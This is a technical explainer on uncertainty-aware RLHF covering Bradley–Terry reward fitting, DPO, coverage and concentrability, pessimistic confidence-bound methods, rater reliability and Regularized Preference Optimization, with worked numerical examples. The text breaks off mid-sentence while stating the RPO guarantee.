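# Uncertainty-aware RLHF for language models: theoretical guarantees and their assumptions

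## Reward uncertainty in RLHF and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score any response, and training then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Those scores are estimates, and some are badly wrong. Uncertainty-aware RLHF methods take this error into account, and several come with a theorem that bounds the harm it can do.

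Programs can often replace human judges in mathematics and coding by checking the answer, but they can't check helpfulness, tone or safety this way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore treat checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since subjective tasks still need human comparisons.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A prompt x is the user's text, and a response a is the model's whole reply. The policy π is the language model treated as a probability distribution, where π(a | x) is the probability of response a to prompt x. RLHF starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers. For each prompt, a rater sees two responses and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on the answers of 21 language models. The prompt is a question about who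 the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer.

Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a true reward r*(x, a) and a rater prefers a to b with probability

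P(a beats b | x) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt would not change them. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward.

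To build the reward model r̂, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust it to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means maximizing the sum, over all n comparisons, of

log σ(r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser)).

In the last stage they train the policy to maximize

E_π[r̂(x, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

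The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. A larger weight β penalizes this divergence more heavily. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety.

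This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, dividing the objective by −β turns it into the task of minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r̂/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which gives log[π/(π_ref exp(r̂/β))]. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, Z(x). What remains to minimize is the KL divergence of π from the rescaled denominator, minus log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, the best policy is

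π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r̂(x, a)/β) / Z(x).

Researchers often shorten this to π ∝ π_ref exp(r̂/β). Because the reward is exponentiated, overrating one response by 1 point multiplies its odds relative to any correctly rated response by e^(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the same formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r̂(x, a) = β log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. But the likelihood contains only the difference between two responses to one prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. The loss for one comparison becomes

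−log σ(β log[π(winner | x)/π_ref(winner | x)] − β log[π(loser | x)/π_ref(loser | x)]).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. It is still subject to reward uncertainty, because β log(π/π_ref) is itself a reward estimate, fitted to the same comparisons with the same likelihood as the reward model in RLHF. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that both methods maximize the estimated reward as if it were the true one.

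### Four sources of reward error

The most familiar source of reward uncertainty is too few comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating uncertainty-aware reward models, calls this uncertainty "epistemic." *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a linear function of d known features. It bounds the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate by a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of comparisons and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the error. The bound measures error only along the directions in which the compared responses differ, so more data help only if they include the responses whose rewards we want to estimate.

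Training also adds randomness. Developers feed the comparisons to the reward model in random batches and often go through them only a few times, so two runs on the same data produce different reward models. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan found such differences among ten identically configured reward models. More comparisons may reduce this variation indirectly, but developers can reduce it directly by repeating the training and averaging the resulting models' scores.

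Raters also disagree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise from ambiguity. A tired rater's mistake is noise, and random mistakes matter less as data accumulate. Ambiguity arises when, for example, one user wants a detailed answer and another finds it too long. More comparisons then give a more precise estimate of a blend of their preferences that may suit neither. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled choices cannot distinguish agreement from an even split. The clearest case is a pair of responses with a 50% win rate, where the estimated reward difference is zero whether every rater is indifferent or half of them feel strongly each way.

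Finally, the model of human choice may be wrong. If people do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, even unlimited data will only yield the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, which may not rank responses as people do.

More data can therefore remove the error from scarce comparisons and random slips, but it can't resolve real disagreement or correct a wrong choice model. Zhu, Barla and their colleagues all assume Bradley–Terry choices from a single true reward, and bound only the estimation error from sampling. Banerjee and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise of unspecified origin to the true reward. This noise can also include training randomness, but it averages to zero, so their model can't represent a systematic bias.

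### Why greedy optimization finds the errors

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2. Raters have seen the two better responses often, and the estimates of their rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.1. They have rarely seen the worst response, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 3. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the worst response gets the highest estimate about 37% of the time, and greedy optimization then picks it. This happens even though each estimate is unbiased, because taking the maximum favors estimates with large upward errors. Subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate before choosing cuts the chance of picking the worst response to about 1%. This is a simple form of pessimism, which means judging each option by a low but plausible estimate of its reward.

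Banerjee and colleagues simulated a case with the same structure, using a reference policy that gives three responses equal probability. Over 1,000 random draws of the reward estimates, policies trained without regard to the variances had a 39% chance of doing worse than the reference policy. Taking the variances into account reduced that chance to 0.15%. Banerjee and colleagues chose the rewards and variances themselves, so the results illustrate a mechanism but do not measure how often it occurs in practice.

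A bigger dataset does not always fix this. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two options, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The dataset holds N noisy scores with a standard deviation of 1, of which N − 1 are for the good option and one is for the bad. Greedy choice errs whenever the bad option's single score beats the average of the good option's scores. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens at least 7.5% of the time for every N of 2 or more, and the exact probability approaches about 16% as N grows. More data doesn't eliminate the error because all of it goes to the option that was already well known. The example uses direct scores, but Zhu and colleagues prove a similar failure for comparisons.

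The best-known early evidence of overoptimization in language models came from Gao and colleagues (2022), who, as Zhu and colleagues recount, observed that the true reward first rose and then fell during policy optimization. The KL penalty slows overoptimization, but it penalizes a given change in probability equally, regardless of how often, if ever, raters have judged the response.

### Coverage

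Whether a dataset can support a guarantee depends on its coverage, meaning how well its responses represent those a given policy would produce. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it for a policy π. When the policy and the data share the same prompt distribution, the coefficient C^π is the smallest number such that, for every prompt x and response a, π(a | x) is at most C^π times the probability of a given x in the data. Single-policy concentrability is C^π for one comparator policy, the policy that a theorem compares with the learned one. All-policy concentrability is the largest C^π among all policies that training could return.

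Take one prompt with two responses, where A makes up 99% of the data and B makes up 1%.

| Policy | Concentrability (largest ratio) |
|---|---|
| always A | 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 |
| A or B with equal chance | 0.5/0.01 = 50 |
| always B | 1/0.01 = 100 |

If A is the better response, single-policy concentrability is 1.01 and all-policy concentrability is 100. Error bounds typically grow with the square root of the ratio of concentrability to sample size, so a method whose bound depends on all-policy concentrability needs about 99 times as much data for the same bound. If B is the better response, both values are 100 and the single-policy guarantee has no advantage, because it tolerates gaps in the data only for responses the comparator policy does not choose.

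For data from the reference policy, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the largest ratio with a less strict measure, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. For the policy that picks A or B with equal chance, this average is about 25, while the largest ratio is 50. The two are equal for a policy that always gives the same response.

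Concentrability can be extremely large for whole texts. If a response has 100 tokens (pieces of words), each with probability one half under the reference policy, the whole response has probability 2^(−100). A comparator that always gives this response has a concentrability of about 10^30, far larger than any dataset. Realistic comparators spread their probability more widely. For example, best-of-16 sampling draws 16 responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It gives no response more than 16 times as often as the reference policy does, so its concentrability is at most 16.

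### Two kinds of guarantee

Most theorems bound the suboptimality gap, J(π*) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the expected true reward of a policy π, π̂ is the policy that training returns, and π* is the comparator. Zhu and colleagues use the best policy under the true reward as the comparator. Huang and colleagues allow any comparator, which is more useful when the data do not cover the best policy, because a bound can still show that π̂ is nearly as good as the best policy that the data do cover.

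Chen and colleagues state a bound of this kind with all its constants. It concerns the rule that chooses among A options by the highest lower confidence bound, when mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is as in their example above. If N is at least 8C log(2/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ 4√(C log(4A/δ)/N),

where C is the concentrability of the best option. Put in the two responses from the table, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If the common response is the better one, the gap is at most 0.09. If the rare one is better, the limit is 0.90, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is hardly a limit at all.

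The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the dataset. If many teams each collected data in the same way and applied the same rule, the bound would hold for at least 95% of them on average. The theorem gives no limit for the rest, and no team can tell from its own data which group it is in. The 95% is not a share of prompts or of good responses, and it depends on the assumptions holding. Raising the confidence level loosens the bound only slightly, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the limit from 0.09 to 0.12. Many other theorems, including that of Huang and colleagues, leave a constant factor unspecified, so they show how the gap shrinks with more data, but a developer cannot compute a limit from them.

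Banerjee and colleagues define degradation risk as the probability that J(π̂) ≤ J(π_ref), meaning that training does not improve true reward over the reference policy. The probability is over the noise in the reward estimate and any randomness in training. Degradation risk depends only on whether true reward improves, so a loss of 0.001 counts as much as a collapse, and a method can have a low risk while improving the policy very little. A gap bound instead limits the size of a loss but not how often losses occur. With the reference policy as comparator, a bound of 0.09 rules out a large loss but allows a small one every time. The two measures differ most clearly for a procedure that returns the reference policy unchanged, which has a gap of zero from the reference policy and a degradation risk of 1.

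## Lower confidence bounds on a linear reward

Pessimism requires a low but plausible estimate of each policy's reward, so we need to know how far off the reward estimates could be. When the reward is linear in known features, a formula gives this margin of error. Zhu and colleagues used it to build a pessimistic version of maximum-likelihood RLHF and proved a bound on its suboptimality gap. They also constructed an example in which greedy optimization keeps failing no matter how many comparisons are collected.

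### How wrong the fitted reward can be

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward for a prompt x and response a is linear in d known features, r*(x, a) = θ*ᵀφ(x, a), where the feature map φ is fixed and the weights θ* are unknown. For a language model, φ(x, a) could be the output of the last hidden layer, and fitting the reward would then mean fitting only a final linear layer. They also assume that φ(x, a) has Euclidean norm at most L and θ* has norm at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

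A comparison of a with b carries information about θ* only through the difference z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b). Averaging zzᵀ over the n comparisons gives a d × d matrix Σ, the data covariance. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀΣu is the mean squared difference between the compared responses along u, and it is near zero if raters hardly ever saw responses that differ in that way. The error bound uses a norm built from this matrix, ‖u‖_M = √(uᵀMu) with M = Σ + λI, where a small positive λ keeps M invertible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

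‖θ̂ − θ*‖_M ≤ f, where f = C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

C is an unspecified constant. γ is the logistic function's smallest slope over the possible reward differences, and it shrinks exponentially as the reward range grows.

The proof compares the gradient of the loss at θ* with the curvature of the loss. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, and its second derivative is the average of σ′(θᵀz)zzᵀ, which is at least γΣ because σ′ is at least γ. The gradient at θ* is an average of n terms, each of which is z times the gap between the rater's actual choice and the probability of that choice. These gaps have mean zero, so they largely cancel, and the squared size of the gradient is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. The loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*, so γ times the squared error is at most the size of the gradient times the error, apart from a small term from λ. Dividing by the error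 gives the bound.

### From a confidence set to a policy

The weight vectors within distance f of θ̂ form an ellipsoid, short in the directions that raters often compared and long in the others. This is the confidence set, and it contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. Pessimistic maximum likelihood judges each policy by the worst weights in the set. If φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, this worst value is

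Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(φ_π − v) − f‖φ_π − v‖_{M⁻¹}.

The reference vector v is a fixed baseline, and an example below shows its purpose. The first term is the estimated reward relative to that baseline. The second term, often called the elliptical penalty, is large when the policy's features differ from v in a direction that few comparisons cover. The algorithm returns the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ.

To see why this helps, measure the true reward J relative to v as well, which shifts every policy by the same amount. Then the gap splits as

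J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. That leaves an error on the comparator π* and an error on the learned policy π̂.

The same split holds for greedy optimization, with the plain estimate in place of Ĵ, but there the problem is the error on the learned policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this error is hard to control because the reward estimate and the policy both depend on the same dataset. Optimization favors responses whose estimated reward is too high. The direct remedy is to make the estimate accurate for every policy that training could return, which requires all-policy coverage.

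If θ* lies in the confidence set, Ĵ is a valid lower bound, so Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) whichever π̂ is selected. The last bracket is then at most zero, and only the error on the comparator remains. The true weights and the worst-case weights are each within f of θ̂, so this error is at most 2f‖φ_π* − v‖_{M⁻¹}.

### The bound and its coverage factor

That is the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

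gap ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) × ‖φ_π* − v‖_{M⁻¹},

where C has absorbed the factor of 2. The square root is the estimation error. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes its two terms equal, so that the whole root falls as 1/√n. The theorem also holds with any other comparator in place of π*.

The last factor measures coverage. Suppose π* differs from v by some vector u. A share p of the comparisons tested exactly this difference, and the rest tested differences perpendicular to u. With λ near zero, the factor is 1/√p, which is 10 if p is 1%. The bound then depends on pn, the number of comparisons that tested the relevant difference.

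Coverage of features is a much weaker requirement than coverage of responses. Concentrability can be extremely large for whole texts, but the factor here can stay close to 1 even for a response that no rater has seen, provided its features combine differences that raters did judge. This is possible because the reward is linear, so the guarantee depends heavily on that assumption.

The paper's two-action example shows what v is for. There is one prompt, with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparisons give information only about the second weight. With v = 0, the coverage factor of the first response is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which grows without limit as λ shrinks. But the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it does not affect the choice between them. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the first weight from the calculation, and the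 factor falls to at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

Xiong and colleagues instead set v to the average features of the reference policy, in a version of the method that keeps the KL penalty. The coverage factor is then zero when the comparator is the reference policy. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on the KL-penalized objective, however poor the data. If the KL penalty is measured from that same reference policy, the learned policy's true reward must be higher than the reference policy's by at least β KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref). The degradation risk is then at most δ, unless training returns the reference policy unchanged.

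This property holds for a penalty on the policy's average features. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward for each response, so in practice it is easier to subtract f‖φ(x, a) − v‖_{M⁻¹} from each response's estimated reward, but this is more pessimistic. If a policy gives responses with features v + u and v − u equally often, its average features are v and the penalty on them is zero, but with per-response penalties each response is penalized by f‖u‖_{M⁻¹}. Xiong and colleagues prove a bound for each version, and the bound for per-response penalties has the larger coverage factor.

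### A case where greedy optimization never recovers

Zhu and colleagues show the harm of greedy optimization with an example that has one prompt, four responses and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response, and its weight is included only because they require the weights to sum to zero.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
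| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ | n − 1 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | θ̂₁ | n |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | θ̂₂ | 0 |

Raters compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the n comparisons, which gives a precise estimate of the second weight. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, is the only evidence about the first weight. Although a₂ is worse than a₃ by 1, it wins with probability σ(−1), about 27%. When it does, the likelihood increases with θ̂₁, and for large n the estimate is positive and limited only by the bound B = 2. Then a₁ appears better than a₄ by θ̂₁, and a₂ appears better than a₃ by the same amount. Greedy optimization therefore picks a₁ or a₂, whose true reward is at least 1 lower than that of a₄.

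For large n, the expected gap is therefore about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues use rougher estimates to prove that it is at least 0.1. They state this bound for every n above 1, but their written proof covers only n above 500.

Pessimism avoids the mistake. Take v = 0, so that a₃ has an estimate of 0 and no penalty. Any valid lower bound on a₁ or a₂ is at most −0.9, which is below a₃'s bound of 0. The penalty on a₄ is f√(n/(n − 1)), which vanishes as n grows, because the many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ tested exactly the feature that a₄ has. With enough data the rule picks a₄, which no rater has seen. With less data it may pick a₃, which gives up 0.1 in reward.

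A simulation of this example, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions, agreed with the theory. As the number of comparisons grew, the error of θ̂ in the data-covariance norm and the pessimistic policy's gap both shrank, but the greedy policy's gap did not. The example was built to defeat greedy optimization, and the failure requires that raters compare a₂ with a₃ only once as the dataset grows. If they did so in a fixed 1% of comparisons, the estimate of the first weight would eventually become accurate, and greedy optimization would succeed too.

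In the worst case, no other method can do much better than pessimistic maximum likelihood. Zhu and colleagues prove that any method has a gap of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage factor at most Λ, provided that Λ ≥ 2, d > 6 and n is at least a constant times dΛ². Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, the first response is either better or worse than the second by Δ, and only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first response. If Δ is about Λ√(d/n), these comparisons are too few to determine which case holds, so any method errs on a sizeable fraction of prompts and loses Δ on each of them. The upper and lower bounds agree in n, d and Λ, but not in the reward range, because only the upper bound contains the factor 1/γ.

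### Faster convergence when one response is clearly best

Those hard problems consist of near ties. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, study the case where each prompt has a unique best response, and prove that for large enough n the expected gap is at most

exp(−n/(C·H)).

H measures how hard the problem is. For each inferior response, the variance factor of its estimated difference from the best response is divided by the square of the true difference, and H is the largest of these ratios. The decay is exponential because a loss occurs only if noise reverses the order of two responses, and the chance of an error that large falls exponentially with the amount of data.

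Their algorithm, RL-LOW, turns the observed win rate of each compared pair into log-odds, which estimate the difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. To compare two responses that raters never saw together, it writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of the feature differences of compared pairs, using the weights that give the smallest variance. It then picks the response with the highest estimated reward, without applying any pessimism.

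The four-response example shows how this fits with the failure of greedy optimization. Let p be the share of comparisons between a₂ and a₃. The ratio for a₁ is 1/p, since a₁ trails a₄ by 1 and the evidence comes only from those comparisons. The ratio for a₃ is 100/(1 − p), since a₃ trails a₄ by only 0.1. At p = 10%, H is about 111 because a₃ and a₄ are nearly tied. At p = 0.1%, H is 1,000 because comparisons between a₂ and a₃ are scarce. In Zhu and colleagues' version, p is 1/n, so H grows in proportion to n and the exponent stays near a constant.

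RL-LOW needs broader coverage. Every difference between two responses to a prompt must be a combination of compared differences. If a problem fails this condition, Chen and Tan prove that no algorithm's gap can vanish on both that problem and some second problem with the same comparisons but different weights. Pessimistic maximum likelihood can still succeed on one of the two if the data cover its best response. But nobody can tune it to reach the exponential rate, because δ would have to be about exp(−n/H), and H depends on the unknown weights. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on n/H, so the rate is the best possible up to constants.

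The worst-case bound is probably more relevant for language models, because a prompt has a vast number of acceptable answers, many of them almost equally good. An answer that trails the best one by 0.01 contributes 10,000 times its variance factor to H, so the exponential decay begins only at sample sizes that nobody collects.

### Raters of unequal reliability

All of these results assume that every rater is equally reliable. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, relax this by letting the choice probability depend on the rater's profile c, such as age, education and familiarity with language models:

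P(a beats b) = σ(s(c)[r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)]).

The scale s(c) is the rater's reliability. If response a's reward is 1 higher than the other response's, a rater with s = 2 prefers a 88% of the time, and one with s = 0.5 prefers it only 62% of the time. At s = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either response, and below zero the rater tends to pick the worse one. Both r* and s are linear in known features. Doubling s and halving r* would leave every probability unchanged, so one coefficient of s is fixed to rule this out.

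The likelihood is no longer convex in both sets of weights together, so the algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the reward and one on the reliability. If it starts close enough to the true weights, and the two sets interact only weakly, its squared error shrinks geometrically to a floor of order 1/n. Nobody can check the starting condition, because the true weights are unknown.

Liu and colleagues then prove that the estimated reward is approximately normal for large n, which gives the confidence interval

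r̂(x, a) ± q√(φ(x, a)ᵀSφ(x, a)/n).

S is the estimated covariance of the reward weights, multiplied by n, and q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Estimating reliability as well widens the interval. The lower end of the interval has the same form as the elliptical penalty. The paper uses it for a pessimistic best-of-N rule, which returns the candidate with the highest lower end and requires no policy training.

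They tested this on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, the dataset that the South African example came from. The 2,048 features came from a frozen language model, OPT-1.3b. A second model generated answers to 805 prompts, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, stood in for the true reward.

| Candidates N | Score, best-of-N | Score, pessimistic best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
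| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism raised the score at every N, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Liu and colleagues also added it to three regularized versions of best-of-N, where it helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. They give no standard errors for these scores. The scores in both columns fell by about 17% between 40 and 128 candidates because of overoptimization, which this form of pessimism barely reduced.

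The intervals are also hard to trust at this size. In simulations with three reward features and two reliability weights, nominal 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time with 200 or 400 comparisons, and about 95% with 600. Those simulations had at least 40 comparisons per weight, but the PRISM model had about 16. The theory also assumes independent comparisons, whereas PRISM raters scored several answers to each prompt, so pairs built from those scores share answers.

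The theorem for pessimistic best-of-N bounds the gap by 3q/√n times a coverage factor for the best candidates. It does not apply with q = 1.96, because the confidence set has to contain all the weights at once. A standard normal vector with 2,048 entries has a length of about 45, so q would have to be roughly that large. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons vary in every feature direction, which is a much stronger condition than coverage of the best response. Its coverage factor is the norm of the averaged features, but the rule chooses a candidate separately for each prompt, so the split of the gap given above would yield only the average of the norms, which is larger.

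The model allows raters to differ in reliability but not in preferences, so a rater with unusual tastes will look unreliable. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) instead allows preferences to differ between groups of raters and computes a separate pessimistic value for each group.

### Reward models with trained features

Developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons instead of freezing the features, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model. The proof relies on the gradient at θ* being small, which holds because each rater's noise multiplies a difference z that does not depend on that noise. Once training has adjusted the features to fit the raters' choices, z depends on the noise too, and the terms may not cancel. Zhu and colleagues list a valid confidence bound for slowly changing features as an open problem.

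The error bound extends to nonlinear rewards if d counts every trainable parameter and the gradient of the reward replaces φ. But f then gains a term that is proportional to the curvature of the reward in its parameters and does not shrink with more data. The other term would also be large for a network with more parameters than comparisons.

The penalty is also hard to compute. With 2,048 fixed features, M has about 4 million entries, and a computer can invert it once and reuse the result for every response. With 1.3 billion trainable parameters, M would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. The matrix in the nonlinear theorem also contains gradients at the true parameters, which are unknown. Xiong and colleagues therefore describe uncertainty estimation for general neural networks as an open problem and use heuristics instead.

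One compromise is to train the whole reward model and then treat its last layer as if it had been fixed. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, assume an infinitely wide network and bound the reward error by an elliptical term in the last-layer features plus a constant. They drop the constant from the penalty because it does not affect which responses look more uncertain. The constant still matters for a guarantee, because an estimate lowered only by the elliptical term may still exceed the true reward, in which case the error on the learned policy is no longer harmless.

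Their matrix also sums the features of individual responses instead of the differences between compared responses. In the example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the uncertainty such a matrix gives for the first weight shrinks with every comparison, although no comparison tests that weight. In their final objective, Zhang and colleagues subtract the features of a reference response, which removes what the policy's responses have in common with that reference but does not correct the matrix. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also builds its confidence set from the features of individual responses, in this case from the fine-tuned model before RLHF, and relies on assumptions to connect them to the covariance of the comparisons.

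A method can also be pessimistic without computing a confidence set. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that standard confidence intervals become intractable for arbitrary policy classes. It instead fits the reward by maximum likelihood while penalizing reward models under which the best achievable value is high. Since comparisons do not fix the absolute level of the reward, the method measures this value relative to a chosen calibration policy, which plays the same role as the reference vector v.

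## An adversarial reward model that becomes an imitation loss

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an idea similar to the one behind *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Its method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), uses DPO's loss plus one term that encourages the policy to imitate good responses. The theorem behind RPO allows reward functions of any form, not only linear ones, but the step from the theorem to the training loss requires a convexity condition that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

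### A policy that plays against its reward model

RPO begins as a game. For a given policy π, an adversary searches a class of reward functions for the r that minimizes

η(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r).

Here L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, the loss that developers minimize to fit a reward model. E_π[r] and E_base[r] are the averages of r over responses from the policy π and from a fixed baseline policy π_base. The algorithm returns the policy for which the adversary's minimum is highest.

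The adversary chooses r to give the policy a low score, but L(r) rises when r contradicts the comparisons. Lowering the reward of a response that raters have often preferred raises L(r) sharply, while lowering the reward of one they have never seen may not raise it at all. The policy therefore gains little from responses whose reward the data do not support, and the method does not need to compute a confidence set. The weight η sets the trade-off between lowering the policy's score and fitting the comparisons.

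The baseline serves the same purpose as the reference vector v in the linear method of Zhu and colleagues. Without the baseline, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount and leave L(r) unchanged.

### From the game to a training loss

The game is impractical for a language model because every candidate policy needs its own search over reward functions. Liu and colleagues simplify it in three steps.

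The first step changes the problem from max over π of min over r to min over r of max over π, so the adversary commits to a reward before the policy responds.

Now the inner problem is the familiar one of maximizing a known reward under a KL penalty. Its solution is π_r ∝ π_ref exp(r/β), and its value is the average of β log Z_r(x) over prompts. What remains is a minimization over r alone:

min_r η E_base[β log Z_r(x) − r(x, a)] + L(r).

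Finally, they write the reward in terms of its own best policy, as DPO does: r(x, a) = β log[π_r(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] + β log Z_r(x). The two log Z_r(x) terms cancel, and the bracket becomes −β log π_r(a | x) + β log π_ref(a | x). The second of these terms does not depend on r and can be dropped. In L(r) only differences between rewards matter, so it turns into the DPO loss. The result is

min_π ηβ E_base[−log π(a | x)] + L_DPO(π).

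The first term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which is small when the policy assigns high probability to the baseline's responses. It appears because the adversary can lower the policy's relative score by raising the reward of the baseline's responses, and the best policy under such a reward produces those responses more often.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. The extra term is then −log π(winner | x). The DPO loss already requires computing this log-probability, so RPO adds no noticeable computation.

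### One comparison and an unseen response

A small example shows what the new term does. It has one prompt, three responses, and a dataset with a single comparison, in which response a beat response b.

| | a | b | c | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
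| The RPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since a and b have the same reference probability, the DPO loss is log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). It is minimized whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) is positive, however the remaining probability is split between a and c. A policy that answers a half the time and c half the time therefore minimizes this loss, although its true reward is lower than the reference policy's. RPO adds the term −ηβ log π(a) to the loss, so its only minimizer is the policy that always answers a.

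The example shows a policy that the DPO loss permits, but training may not find it. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, every gradient step would raise a's score, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged, so c's probability would fall. In a neural network, the responses share parameters, so a step that makes a more likely relative to b can also make c more likely. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues, who devised the original version of the example, trained a small network on eight prompts with eight responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses gradually falls when language models are trained with DPO. The lost probability must go to other responses, though some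 of these may be as good as the chosen one.

The gradients support the same conclusion. For each comparison, DPO moves the policy along ∇log π(winner) − ∇log π(loser), and β affects only the size of the step. Both probabilities can fall along this direction, as long as the loser's falls faster. The imitation term changes the direction by adding a multiple of ∇log π(winner).

But it does not protect against a wrong label. In the example, b would win the comparison 38% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. In those cases RPO would always answer b, giving a true reward of 0.5, which is also below the reference policy's.

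### The guarantee

The main theorem concerns the original game, before the exchange. It assumes that the true reward r* belongs to the class and that every reward in the class lies between 0 and R_max. It measures the size of the class by a covering number M, the number of functions needed so that every reward in the class is within a tiny distance ε of one of them. With n comparisons, ε is 1/(6(1 + e^(R_max))n). Write K for (1 + e^(R_max))². The settings are

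η = (1/K)√(24 log(M/δ)/n) and β = 1/√n,

and with probability at least 1 − δ the gap to a comparator policy π* is at most

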